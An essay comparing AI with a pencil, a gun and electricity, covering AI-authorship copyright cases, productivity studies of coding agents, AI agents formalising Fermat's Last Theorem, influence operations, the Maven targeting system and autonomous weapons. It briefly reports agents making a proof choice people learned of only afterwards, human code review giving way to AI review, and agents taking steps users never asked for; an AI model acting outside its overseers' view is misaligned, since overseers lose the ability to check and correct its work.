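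Prompts alone are not enough to copyright an AI-generated work, according to Privacy World's *Copyrighting AI-Generated Works Requires Sufficient Human Control Over the Expressive Elements* (2025). The Copyright Office's report gives the example of a prompt for a cat in a robe, wearing glasses, smoking a pipe and reading the Sunday newspaper. The resulting picture had all of these, but the prompt did not specify the cat's breed, pose or expression. The user also had not asked for the human hand that held the newspaper in the picture.

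The computer scientist Stephen Thaler went to the opposite extreme and named his machine as the author. He tried to register *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, a picture that his "Creativity Machine" had produced on its own (Bomboy, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*, 2026). In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court upheld the Copyright Office's refusal, reasoning that the Copyright Act ties authorship to things a machine lacks, such as a lifespan, heirs and the capacity to own property. Thaler also argued that he was the author himself because he had built and used the machine, but he raised this too late for the court to consider. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026, although according to Morgan Lewis' *Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted Works* (2026), it can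 still take up the question of human authorship in future.

Jason Allen's case is harder because he says he made the picture himself. Allen used the image generator Midjourney to create *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which won a prize at the Colorado State Fair in 2022. He reported entering at least 624 prompts before he was satisfied. The Copyright Office refused to register the image unless he gave up his claim to the parts Midjourney had generated, and he sued. The Artificial Inventor Project's *Allen v Perlmutter* records that in August 2025 Allen asked the court to decide the case without a trial, that the law professor Edward Lee filed a brief supporting him in September, and that Allen answered the government's own motion on 16 January 2026.

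The best argument for treating the prompter as an author compares prompting to photography. A street photographer may control neither the people nor the light, and may take hundreds of frames to get one good picture, but copyright law protects that picture regardless of how many details the photographer planned. Someone who revises a prompt 600 times has also pursued an idea, judged each result and rejected most of them. The Beijing Internet Court accepted a similar argument in *Li v. Liu* (2023), finding that a user's prompts and settings were enough to make him the author of an AI image.

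The Copyright Office replies that revising a prompt is like rolling the dice again, which gives the user more pictures to choose from but no more control over any of them. Similarly, someone who commissions a portrait and sends it back 600 times has shown patience and taste, but the painter is still its author. The dispute is therefore about whether prompting is more like aiming a camera or briefing an artist, which depends on the software. When Sarony moved a lamp, he could foresee where the shadow would fall. Users have similar control if an image generator lets them place each figure and adjust the light, but not if they just type one sentence.

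If an image generator is like a pencil, the user should own the picture in all these cases. Under the Copyright Office's rule, a picture made by prompts alone has no author, so anyone may copy it. This shows that using a machine is different from deciding what it makes, even in law, but it does not show that the image generator is an agent.

### How large the gains are

Programming is a good place to measure the gains, because programmers adopted AI early and the software they use records their work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer called for them to use AI to double their output within a year. The average developer made 21.2 pull requests (proposed code changes) a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, about 2.1 times as many.

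AI need not have caused the whole increase, so the researchers compared each developer with their own earlier record and with colleagues whose use of AI had not changed that month. Their model uses logarithms, which allow separate effects to be added together. Starting to use AI contributed 0.11, and the experience that a typical developer had built up by April 2026 contributed another 0.27:

e^(0.11 + 0.27) = e^0.38 ≈ 1.46

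On this estimate, developers produced about 46% more pull requests than they would have without AI. This figure is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. Two stricter methods give average gains of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the usual 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with use. The company paid for unlimited access to AI tools, so most firms would probably see smaller gains.

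A 46% gain in pull requests would be large for a tool that aids one person's work, but a pull request is only a step towards useful software. The researchers Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, MIT Sloan reported in September 2026.

Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, suggests how both figures could be true. If coding makes up a share f of the work behind a release, and AI makes coding s times faster, then releases become faster by a factor of:

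1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

A rise of 180% means s = 2.8. For releases to rise by 30%, f must be about 0.36, so coding would be a little over a third of the work. Even if AI made coding instantaneous, releases could rise by only 56%, because people would still need as long as before to decide what to build, test it and review it. This is a rough illustration, since it uses the highest figure for activity and assumes that more activity means faster work, but it explains why a tool that helps with one task may bring only modest gains in the work as a whole.

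The limit applies only while people do the other tasks themselves. At the company that He and colleagues studied, people had begun to hand code review to AI as well. By April 2026, AI was writing about 90% of the pull requests, and each reviewer had about twice as many to review as before. The share that at least one human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share that people commented on fell from 39% to 21%.

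The pencil analogy leaves out these effects on colleagues, because a person who writes faster with a pencil does not usually double someone else's workload. The analogy has so far been right that the harms are small, since the share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise. But that measure misses some defects, and code that has become harder to maintain may cause trouble only years later.

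The decline in human review extends beyond one company. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI. The rate was only slightly lower for AI-written changes that didn't come from "fleet operators" of AI agents, and the difference disappeared once the researchers weighted by contributor. For fleet operators, the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

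The user's knowledge still matters. The AI company Anthropic analysed about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, and found that success depended on how well users understood their problem, not on whether they had trained as programmers. This finding fits the pencil analogy, because a pencil is more useful to someone who knows what to write. It fits an agent equally well, because a hired assistant can also do better work for an employer who explains the problem well.

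### Fermat's Last Theorem

The pencil analogy fits least well when one person starts a project and AI agents do nearly all of the work. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. Mathematicians expected it to take years to formalise a proof of the theorem, which means rewriting it so that a computer can check every step. In August 2026, dozens of AI agents did it in 11 days under one researcher, Tianyi Peng. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that the agents wrote 13 million lines in the programming language Lean and proved about 29,500 intermediate theorems.

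Peng set out to see whether Anthropic's model Claude could make progress on this theorem. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, people wrote one line of Lean, the statement of the theorem, and no mathematics. Peng sometimes suggested priorities, such as "push [the] Mazur [theorem] to be done soon". The most important human decision was probably to move the Claude agents to Prove2Me, a platform from Peng's group at Columbia University that keeps a map of the statements that still need proofs. In early attempts the agents had lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively, but they succeeded after the move.

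The agents made most of the choices needed to get from the goal to the finished proof. They wrote the intermediate statements, checked whether these were true and searched for proofs. On the fifth day, an agent that was stuck on one method found an algebraic method that worked. On the ninth, an agent found a neat way to prove a lemma by counting zeros on a circle, but this needed a result the project did not yet have, so the agent went back to its earlier plan. On the last day, one agent approved a false lemma, and another found a counterexample before any other work relied on it.

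In one case, people learned of a choice only after the agents had made it. Part of the proof relies on work by the mathematician Barry Mazur, who published different arguments in 1977 and 1978. After that part was finished, a human reviewer's remark led an agent to reread it and discover that the agents had followed the 1977 argument. Peng's request to have the theorem done soon did not determine which argument to use.

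Anthropic later repeated the project with 1,000 agents and no researcher directing them. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agents took 28.7 hours and wrote a proof one-seventh as long as the first. This time, people gave them more mathematics at the start: 60 statements to prove, a one-sentence sketch of the classical route, definitions, and 47 lemmas that agents had proved in the first run. The table shows who made the main choices.

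| Choice | First run, 11 days | Second run, 28.7 hours |
|---|---|---|
| **Which theorem to prove** | Peng and his team | Anthropic staff |
| **The main route** | Earlier mathematicians, whose published proof the agents followed | The same, with a sketch from staff |
| **Intermediate statements** | Agents | Staff supplied 59, agents added thousands |
| **How to share out the work** | Agents, on a platform that people designed | Agents, after staff appointed one lead and 999 helpers |
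| **What to do next** | Agents, with occasional requests from Peng | Agents |
| **How to prove each statement** | Agents | Agents |

The entry for the main route gives Lanier some support. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who leads a human project to formalise the theorem, wrote that the first proof "just faithfully follows the early literature on the proof and adds nothing", according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. The agents also adapted 106 files from earlier human projects. So the result rests on many people's work, but most of them had no part in the run, and none told an agent which lemma to try or when to give up on a method. Buzzard had a five-year grant to work from the same literature, because turning it into Lean still requires an enormous number of decisions.

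The second run shows that agents can also make decisions a manager would normally make. *Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов самостоятельно восстановить доказательство теоремы Ферма за 28,7 часа* (2026), a Russian news report, describes how the lead agent put off the statements its helpers considered too hard and moved almost all of the helpers to ten easier ones. After the agents had proved most of the rest, it sent about 750 helpers to the hardest part, the Langlands–Tunnell theorem, although one agent had earlier put the chance of finishing it below 1%. The helpers divided the work into 2,418 smaller tasks and proved the theorem with less than half an hour left in the run.

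Under the Copyright Office's standard, Peng probably has no claim to most of the first proof's 13 million lines, though he would be the proof's author if AI were a pencil. He gave a one-line goal and a few requests about priorities, which determined even less of the result than Allen's 624 prompts did.

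## The gun: AI as a weapon that depends on its user

Unlike a pencil, which mostly affects the person writing with it, a gun matters because of what its owner can do to other people. People who compare AI with a gun expect it to do serious but limited harm, since a gunman can kill dozens of people but cannot destroy a city. They also expect many people to have AI and a person to choose each use of it. Even so, they disagree about whom the law should restrain. It can restrain users through licences and punishment, sellers through duties to check their customers, or makers through design rules and liability for what buyers do. An AI company is often both maker and seller, since it builds the model and sells access to it.

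### Dean's case for arming everyone

Dean, writing in September 2023, uses the gun to argue against regulating AI. Nuclear safety depends on limiting the bombs to a few rational holders, who know that an attack would destroy their own side too. But Dean thinks a society is safest when ordinary people own guns, because the best answer to a mass shooter is another armed person. Dean also argues that the result is tyranny if only the state has guns and plunder if only criminals do. Dean applies the same reasoning to intelligence. Just as a defendant needs a lawyer because the prosecutor knows the law, a person facing someone else's powerful AI needs an AI of their own. Dean therefore wants governments to leave AI alone and nonprofit money to support open models such as Llama 2, which people can run on their own machines.

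Some of Dean's examples support the opposite conclusion. Age-of-consent laws and laws against cheating the elderly protect the weaker party by restricting the stronger one, not by making the weaker party cleverer. A lawyer does strengthen the defendant, but states license lawyers and can disbar them, and a judge enforces the rules of the trial.

A bigger problem is that a gun protects its owner mainly by threatening the attacker, which works only if the owner can tell who is attacking. People who spread propaganda or break into computers over the internet usually hide their identity, so the victim has nobody to threaten. AI can instead defend computers by finding weaknesses for their owners to repair. One repair can protect every copy of a program, which supports Dean's case, but an attacker needs only one weakness that somebody has left open. Whether wide access to AI makes people safer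 depends on the kind of attack, and we can learn little about that from experience with guns.

### "Guns don't kill people, people kill people"

The best-known argument about guns and their users is a slogan of the National Rifle Association (NRA), the American gun-rights group. After two mass shootings in 2019, as New Global Politics recalls, President Trump gave his own version, in which mental illness and hatred pull the trigger. As an argument against gun laws, the slogan has four steps:

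1. A gun kills nobody until a person chooses to fire it.
2. The gun makes no important difference to whether that person kills.
3. Therefore the person is to blame, and the gun is not.
4. Therefore laws should deal with dangerous people and leave guns alone.

Accidents aside, everyone accepts that a person has to fire the gun. DeCosse agrees in *Time to Re-Think a Bad Slogan* and adds that nobody on the other side of the debate ever claimed that guns kill by themselves. A chatbot that writes a threatening letter on request likewise depends on a person. An AI agent depends less on its user, since it may take a harmful step that the user never asked for.

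The claim that the gun makes no important difference is much weaker, because the weapon can determine whether a quarrel ends in a wound or a death. In 1968 the criminologist Franklin Zimring found that gun attacks in Chicago were about five times as likely to be fatal as knife attacks. He argued that most of the killings grew out of quarrels much like the ones behind the knife attacks, which counts against the explanation that people set on killing choose guns.

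Researchers who study the misuse of AI ask a similar question about "uplift", meaning how much the system increases the chance that someone attempts a harmful act or succeeds at it. Knowing that a human typed the request isn't enough to determine uplift, which can be close to zero for a task that a search engine already makes easy and large for one that used to require an expert.

### Whether a technology can be neutral

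Defenders of the slogan often rely on value neutrality, the thesis that a technology is neither good nor bad in itself and that only its uses are. The philosopher Joseph Pitt gave it a full defence in 2014. Miller, in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, reconstructs the argument:

1. If an object contains values in more than a trivial sense, people must be able to identify them by observing the object.
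2. People cannot identify values in this way.
3. Therefore objects contain no values, or contain them only in a trivial sense.

Pitt's main example is a set of low bridges over the parkways of Long Island. The political theorist Langdon Winner had claimed that the planner Robert Moses built them low to keep out buses and the Black New Yorkers who rode them to the beaches. Historians dispute the story, but Pitt's objection doesn't depend on whether it is true. He asks the reader to look at the blueprint and point to the racism. The reader can point only to a number for the height of the bridge, which looks just like the number for the depth of the roadbed. Pitt accepts that bridges contain values in the trivial sense that every design results from human decisions, and all decisions involve values. But he thinks this is as true of a dinner menu as of a bridge, so it tells us nothing special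 about technology.

Miller replies that people can find the values in an object by asking what its features are for. If a function serves some value, requires certain physical features, and is the only reasonable justification for those features, then the object embodies the value. For example, many city benches have high bars between the seats, which nobody needs for sitting but which stop homeless people from sleeping there. Miller also argues that the point is not trivial, because objects outlast the decisions behind them. If Winner's story is true, the bridges kept buses out long after most Americans had turned against segregation.

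Heyndels (2023), in *Technology and Neutrality*, finds Miller's reply unconvincing but also rejects Pitt's argument. Pitt looks for values among bricks and measurements, as though a purely physical description of a bridge could be complete. But people make artefacts for a purpose, so any proper description of an artefact must mention its function and its makers' intentions. Heyndels also notes that because Pitt claims technologies cannot embody values, a single clear counterexample would refute him, even if hammers and many other things are neutral.

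The claim that tools are value-neutral is more plausible for guns than for the AI systems that people compare with them. A hunting rifle fires a bullet with enough force to kill, but hunters have a lawful reason to want that, so the rifle is not a clear counterexample. A chatbot is a better one. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026), ChatGPT refused to help someone linked to Chinese law enforcement plan an online campaign against the Japanese prime minister. Developers train a model to refuse such requests because they have judged that people should not do certain things with it, and it is hard to think of another justification for the feature.

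### How a gun changes its user

In *Pandora's Hope*, the French philosopher Bruno Latour (1999) argues that both sides of the gun debate make the same mistake of assuming that the person and the gun have fixed natures. As a result, "guns kill people" gives the weapon too large a role, and the NRA's slogan gives it too small a role. Latour imagines an angry person who wants revenge but is too weak to take it. When this person picks up a gun, the two form a new actor, a "citizen-gun", whose goal may differ from the person's original one. Someone who only wanted to injure an enemy may now want to kill. Latour concludes that neither people nor guns kill, and that responsibility must be shared among everything that contributed to the act.

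The claim that holding a gun changes what people want is psychological, and the personal testimony is mixed. Miller carried an M-16 for about three years in a non-combat military role and says it felt like carrying a heavy broomstick. Miller contrasts this with Geoffrey Canada, who grew up in the South Bronx and carried a gun as a teenager. Canada felt like a superhero and knew that sooner or later he would pull the trigger. DeCosse's account, in which a gun helps to form habits, explains the difference better than Latour's example does. Those habits may be careful in a family that hunts and violent in somebody who sees the weapon as a way to solve problems.

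Holding the gun partly responsible makes little sense. A gun is not an agent under Kenton and colleagues' causal test, because it would fire just the same if its barrel pointed at its owner. Latour's redescription of the gun as "what the gun lobby puts in the hands of unsuspecting children" is more helpful because it brings in the people who made, sold and promoted the gun, who can answer for what they did.

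His idea of a combined actor fits a chatbot better than a gun. A gun can affect its owner's goals only by being there, but a chatbot can also affect them through its replies. Someone who asks how to embarrass a rival may come away with a plan for a month-long campaign that they wouldn't have thought of alone.

A more modest reply to the slogan requires no theory of values or of combined actors. Edge's *Technologies Have Biases* observes that guns are much more biased towards killing than pillows, although people have killed with pillows too. A design makes some uses easier than others, and people do more of what is easy. Pitt could accept this without giving up value neutrality, but it defeats the claim that the gun makes no important difference.

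A language model's bias is harder to describe than a gun's. The model reduces the work of writing and programming for honest and dishonest people alike. It helps most with schemes that need a lot of text or code, such as sending a different false message to each of a million people.

### Why blaming the user does not settle the law

Guns could need rules even if the user deserved all the blame for every shooting, because blame concerns a past act, while a rule is meant to reduce future harm. Governments require car makers to fit seat belts, and pharmacists keep some drugs behind the counter, even though drunk drivers are fully to blame for their crashes and poisoners for their murders.

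The earlier example had ten million gun owners and an expected 1,000 deaths a year. A design rule that let half the victims survive would cut deaths to 500, but every attacker would be just as guilty as before.

Other people can share the blame with the user. If a dealer sells a pistol to a man who has just announced that he will shoot his brother, the dealer is partly to blame, though the killer is no less guilty. Pitt worries that critics of neutrality allow people to excuse themselves by blaming a machine. Miller answers that claims of neutrality can also serve as an excuse, since arms companies avoid responsibility by describing their products as neutral tools. The Society Pages (2012) adds that choosing what to invent already expresses the values of a person and a culture.

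None of this shows that any particular rule is good. A rule may burden millions of lawful owners, or criminals may easily avoid it. These serious objections concern the rule's effects, so settling who is to blame does not answer them.

### Two legal rules for makers

The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act of 2005 blocks most civil suits against American gun makers and sellers over crimes that other people commit with their products. Victims may sue over a defective design, but if someone fired the gun in a deliberate criminal act, the Act treats that act as the sole legal cause of the injury. This comes close to writing the slogan "guns don't kill people, people kill people" into law. Other exceptions are more useful to victims, who can sue a seller who supplied a gun to somebody obviously dangerous, or a company that caused the harm by knowingly breaking a law on the sale or marketing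 of guns.

Mexico tried to use the exception for knowing violations when it sued several American gun makers in 2021. It alleged that they had assisted illegal sales by supplying dealers they knew were selling to traffickers for the drug cartels. In *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), the US Supreme Court unanimously ruled against Mexico. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that knowing some dealers will break the law, and failing to stop them, is different from helping them. Mexico had not identified particular criminal sales that the makers had assisted. It also pointed to guns designed to appeal to cartel members, but the Court noted that many law-abiding people buy those models too.

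The other rule comes from a lawsuit that film studios brought against Sony because owners of its Betamax video recorder were copying television programmes. In *Sony v. Universal* (1984), the Supreme Court decided by five votes to four that a company may sell a copying device if it is "capable of substantial noninfringing uses". Recording a programme to watch it later was such a use, so Sony was not liable for customers who broke copyright law. In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), the Court added that a company loses this protection if it encourages its customers to infringe.

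If lawmakers gave AI developers the protection that gun makers have, a developer would usually owe nothing to the victims of a user's crime, even if it could have prevented the crime cheaply. The main exception would be for developers that knowingly broke a specific law, so a developer's liability would depend largely on whether lawmakers had also imposed specific safety duties.

The rule in *Sony* applies only to copyright, but courts or lawmakers could extend it. An extended rule would protect the developer of a general chatbot, since most of its uses are lawful, but not a company that trained a model to write scam messages and advertised it to criminals. The rule separates general products from criminal ones quite well, but it gives makers of general products little financial reason to add safeguards.

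The Court in *Sony* noted that the evidence showed no contact between the company and its users except at the moment of sale. OpenAI runs ChatGPT on its own computers and handles every request, so it may learn of a particular crime while the user is still preparing it. That is much closer to the kind of knowledge that Mexico failed to show. Both rules also assume that a customer broke the law, so neither fits California's suit against OpenAI, which concerns a break-in that no customer ordered.

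### What misuse looks like in practice

In October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had banned ChatGPT accounts behind two influence campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian. The gun analogy is right that people were in charge, since they chose the aims and the targets. The Russian operators wanted to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed* describes how they ran a fake research organisation, the Social Research Center, and tricked local people into working for it. OpenAI rated the Russian campaign Category 5 on a six-point impact scale, the highest rating it had given.

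AI did little of the damage in this campaign, where it was closer to a pencil than a gun. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) reports that the deceived employees appear to have produced most of the centre's original content. KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that the operators mostly used ChatGPT to write accounts of their work for their superiors. In one account, they described posing as an education authority in Peru and persuading schools to hold events featuring Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet confirmed one event, and after a Polish news report about it, a far-right member of the European Parliament suggested an entry ban on Bandera's supporters. The trick on the schools would have worked without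 AI.

The Iranian operators relied on ChatGPT more. They used it to polish articles by seven invented journalists and to write pitches to editors. About a dozen outlets published nearly 100 of the articles between July 2025 and October 2026. The operators also generated batches of political comments for social media, which attracted little engagement, according to Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns*.

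These are only the campaigns OpenAI caught, and more careful operators may achieve more. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, thinks the Russians' use of AI as a shortcut helped expose them.

A gun maker could not have caught them this way, because it learns nothing about what its customers do after the sale. A company that hosts its own model can look for misuse, refuse a request and close an account. OpenAI cut off a developer who had used ChatGPT to make a rifle aim and fire on spoken commands, as The Truth About Guns reports. But a banned user can switch to another company's model, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that some users already use different models for different parts of an operation. A developer that releases a model's weights has less control, as the table shows.

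| What the maker can do | Gun | Model on the developer's computers | Model with public weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Remove a harmful use before release** | Hardly at all | In part | In part, but others may restore it |
| **Refuse a particular use** | No | Yes, if the system recognises it | Only through training that others may undo |
| **See what users are doing** | No | Yes | No, once people run it themselves |
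| **Take it away from a user** | No | Yes, by closing the account | No |

The Chinese company Moonshot tried to remove a harmful use of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro before releasing the weights. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data and practice tasks but kept general programming. On a test of finding and exploiting software weaknesses, the model scored 81.0%, while a similar version without the removal scored 90.5%. The removal thus doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. But the previous model had scored only 33%, according to The Next Web, so Moonshot gave up about one-sixth of the improvement over that model.

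A gunsmith can do nothing comparable. A rifle that can kill a deer can kill a person, because both uses need the same barrel, powder and bullet. Some guns have locks that recognise the owner's fingerprint, but the owner can still fire at anyone. The high score that remained suggests that programming and hacking are also hard to separate, since someone who understands how a program works already understands much of how it fails.

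Moonshot said it did not want to release weights that would advance the frontier of hacking ability. It also argued, much as Dean would, that open models help more organisations inspect and secure their own software. The company has had little control over who uses the weights since they became public on 4 November 2026. People with the right data can also try to train the missing skills back in. Britain's AI Security Institute warns that the growing hacking ability of open models creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder.

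### Maven and the school in Minab

In war, the gun analogy places responsibility with the soldier who fires and the officers who gave the order. Maven, an AI-enabled military system from the American company Palantir, makes the analogy harder to apply. In the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, Newsweek reported in November. One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab.

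According to Newsweek, press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its own findings by 26 November. Outlook India reported in September that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

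These statements could all be true. Software can work as its makers intended and still show an officer an old record that lists a school as a military building. The officer then makes the final decision and gets it wrong. Palantir was talking about faults in its software and Amodei about who makes the final decision, so neither contradicts the officials who say that people trusted AI too much. But none of the statements establishes what AI contributed at Minab.

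To know whether human approval was a real check, one would need to know how many people reviewed the targets, what they could see and how often they said no. The number of strikes alone doesn't show this. A single officer who approved 1,000 targets one after another in 24 hours would have about 86 seconds for each, while twenty teams working at the same time would have almost half an hour.

A gun gives its user no information about the target, whereas a targeting system such as Maven helps form the belief the user acts on. That makes Maven more like Aristotle's look-out, whose warning the pilot may have no time to check. If a pilot wrecks the ship by steering on a false warning, the pilot made the final decision, but investigators would also want to question the look-out.

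Governments and companies also disagree about whether the maker may restrict military use. The US Department of War wanted Claude to be available for "all lawful use", while Anthropic wanted limits. In a conversation presented by the Hoover Institution, Dean Ball and the broadcaster Russ Roberts discuss whether a private company can insist on such limits in its contracts, including limits on autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Rifle makers rarely face this question because an army can fire a rifle it has bought without the maker's help.

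### Weapons that select their own targets

The International Committee of the Red Cross defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. The Israeli Harpy, a drone that entered service in the 1990s, is an early example. Its operators send it to an area where they expect enemy radar, and it circles until it detects a signal, then dives at the source.

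A person still decides to launch the Harpy and chooses the time and area, but doesn't choose which radar it will destroy and may not know whether there is one. The slogan's opening premise, that a person chooses to fire, is therefore true of the launch but not of the particular target. This is why some philosophers fear a responsibility gap when such a weapon hits the wrong thing.

A weapon can select its target without being much of an agent. The Harpy follows a fixed rule, as an ordinary guided missile does, so its operators can predict fairly well what it will attack. A weapon that changed how it searched when the enemy changed tactics would be harder to predict.

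Rules for guns can concentrate on people, because a gun doesn't choose its targets. Rules for autonomous weapons also have to restrict what the weapon itself may attack. In 2021 the Red Cross recommended banning autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects nobody can adequately predict. For other autonomous weapons, it proposed human supervision and limits on the kinds of targets, the area and duration of operation, and the situations in which armies use them.

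On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons. The Science Diplomat reported that experts have two years to write the text, but the governments did not decide whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

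## Electricity: AI as a technology that changes the whole economy

The comparison with electricity is about AI's effect on the whole economy. Its best-known version comes from the computer scientist Andrew Ng. In 2017, when he was chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, he said that "AI is the new electricity", according to insideHPC's *Andrew Ng on why Artificial Intelligence is the New Electricity* (2017). He saw a clear path for AI to transform many industries, as electricity had transformed farming, transport, communication and manufacturing.

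Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Andrew Ng* (2017) quotes Ng as having a hard time thinking of an industry that AI would not transform "in the next several years". The history of electricity supports the idea that AI will reach every industry, but not that it will do so this soon, since American factories took about forty years to make large gains from electric power. Ng thought the main obstacles were shortages of data and of people who could adapt AI to each business. Chatbots have since reduced both shortages, because a company can instruct them in ordinary language without training its own model.

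In the same talk, Ng said that AI software would compete directly with many people for their jobs. The electricity analogy is of little help here, because factory motors mostly replaced steam engines and water wheels rather than workers.

### Three criteria for a general-purpose technology

Economists call a technology like electricity a general-purpose technology. Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg set out three criteria in 1995: most industries use the technology, it keeps improving, and it prompts further inventions in the industries that use it.

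In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) compare the light bulb with the dynamo, or electric generator, to show why the criteria matter. The light bulb raised output per hour as it spread, because people could see their work better and had fewer accidents. Once every workplace had light bulbs, output per hour stayed higher, but light bulbs no longer added to its growth. The dynamo led to new kinds of factory and new industrial processes, each of which brought another burst of growth.

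AI easily meets the criterion of wide use if that means having many kinds of use. Programmers, mathematicians, propagandists and armies all use it, and Baily and colleagues draw on case studies from finance, health care, information services and electricity generation. It is less clear how deeply AI is used. Baily and colleagues cite a 2025 survey by the consultancy McKinsey in which more than 80% of firms using generative AI saw no tangible effect on company-wide earnings. Former Federal Reserve vice chair Lael Brainard says in *Artificial intelligence structural shifts and monetary policy* (2025) that AI has the hallmarks of a general-purpose technology but is still at an early stage of diffusion.

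The evidence for further inventions is more mixed. AI has made new products possible, such as coding agents, and has changed how mathematicians can check proofs. But in programming, the industry that adopted AI earliest, the amount of code has grown much faster than the number of finished releases. Baily and colleagues also see AI as an invention that improves research, as the compound microscope did. If they are right, some of AI's largest effects will come through discoveries in other fields.

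AI most clearly meets the criterion of continual improvement. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* tested four measures of progress and found that progress on three had sped up at about the time developers began training models to reason at length before answering. Progress on the fourth stayed steady, possibly because that measure allows a model only five attempts at writing working code and no outside tools.

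So AI is probably a general-purpose technology. This is little help in predicting when the gains will arrive, since electricity met the same criteria during the decades when factories gained little from it.

### Why factories waited

The economic historian Paul David explained in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) why the productivity gains from electricity did not arrive until the 1920s. In 1899, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and their share did not pass half until the early 1920s.

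In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long iron shaft, and belts ran from the shaft to each machine. Owners put the machines where the shaft could reach them, often on several floors, even if materials had to travel back and forth. The whole shaft had to turn even when only one machine was in use, and a fault in it could stop every machine.

Replacing the steam engine with an electric motor saved some energy but solved none of these problems. Many owners then tried a compromise in which several motors each drove a short shaft for a group of machines. Once each machine had its own motor, owners could put up lighter, single-storey buildings and stop one machine without stopping the rest.

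Owners had a good reason to wait before building electric factories. Suppose an old factory costs $100,000 a year to run and its owner has already paid for the building. A new electric factory would cost only $70,000 a year to run, but loan payments on the building would add $40,000 a year, bringing the total to $110,000. The owner saves money by keeping the old factory until it wears out. A newcomer would have to pay for a building with either design, so they would choose the electric factory at $110,000 a year over the old design at $140,000.

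Cheaper power also mattered. According to David, factory electrification gained real momentum only after 1914–17, when the price of electricity from central power stations fell substantially relative to other prices. He calculated that the growth in electric motors could statistically account for about half of the acceleration in manufacturing productivity in the 1920s.

If AI follows the same pattern as electricity, new and fast-growing firms will gain first, because they have fewer old arrangements to replace. Firms whose old systems still work and are expensive to replace will change last.

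An office mostly has to replace job descriptions, contracts, approval rules and old software. These don't wear out on a fixed schedule, so some firms may change them in a year and others may keep them for decades. AI can also help with the redesign, as Nielsen pointed out, whereas electric motors couldn't help plan factory layouts.

Relying on one historical case is risky. The economist Paul Krugman calls electrification a good example but gives two others equal weight. The great productivity boom after the Second World War did not depend on radical new technologies, and the boom that computers brought in the 1990s and early 2000s ended disappointingly soon. Someone who expected in 1999 that computers would repeat the history of electricity would have been right about the delay before productivity rose but too optimistic about how long the boom would last.

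### Acemoglu's estimate

The economist Daron Acemoglu made one of the best-known attempts to put a number on AI's gains in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He forecast its effect on total factor productivity, the amount an economy produces from a given quantity of labour and capital, over the following ten years. The method rests on a result in economics called Hulten's theorem, which for small changes gives:

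productivity gain = share of tasks affected, by value × average cost saving on those tasks

Acemoglu found each input in two steps:

1. Earlier research suggested that AI could affect about 20% of the tasks in the American economy, by value. A study of computer vision suggested that automation would be worth its cost within ten years for about 23% of such tasks. The share of tasks affected is therefore 0.20 × 0.23 = 0.046, or 4.6%.
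2. Experiments with early AI tools showed average savings of about 27% in labour costs. Labour makes up a little over half of the cost of the tasks, so the saving on total cost is about 14.4%.

Multiplying them gives 0.046 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066, or a gain of 0.66% over the decade. The American economy gains roughly that much from all sources in an ordinary year. Acemoglu then lowered the figure to about 0.53%, because the experiments had tested tasks that are easy for AI to learn.

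The result depends heavily on the inputs, which are based on the AI of 2022 and 2023. The table shows the ten-year gain for other values. A share of 20% would mean that every task in Acemoglu's original group becomes worth automating, and a saving of 27% would mean that other costs fall as much as labour costs.

| Share of tasks affected | Saving of 14.4% | Saving of 27% | Saving of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
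| **4.6%** | 0.66% | 1.2% | 2.3% |
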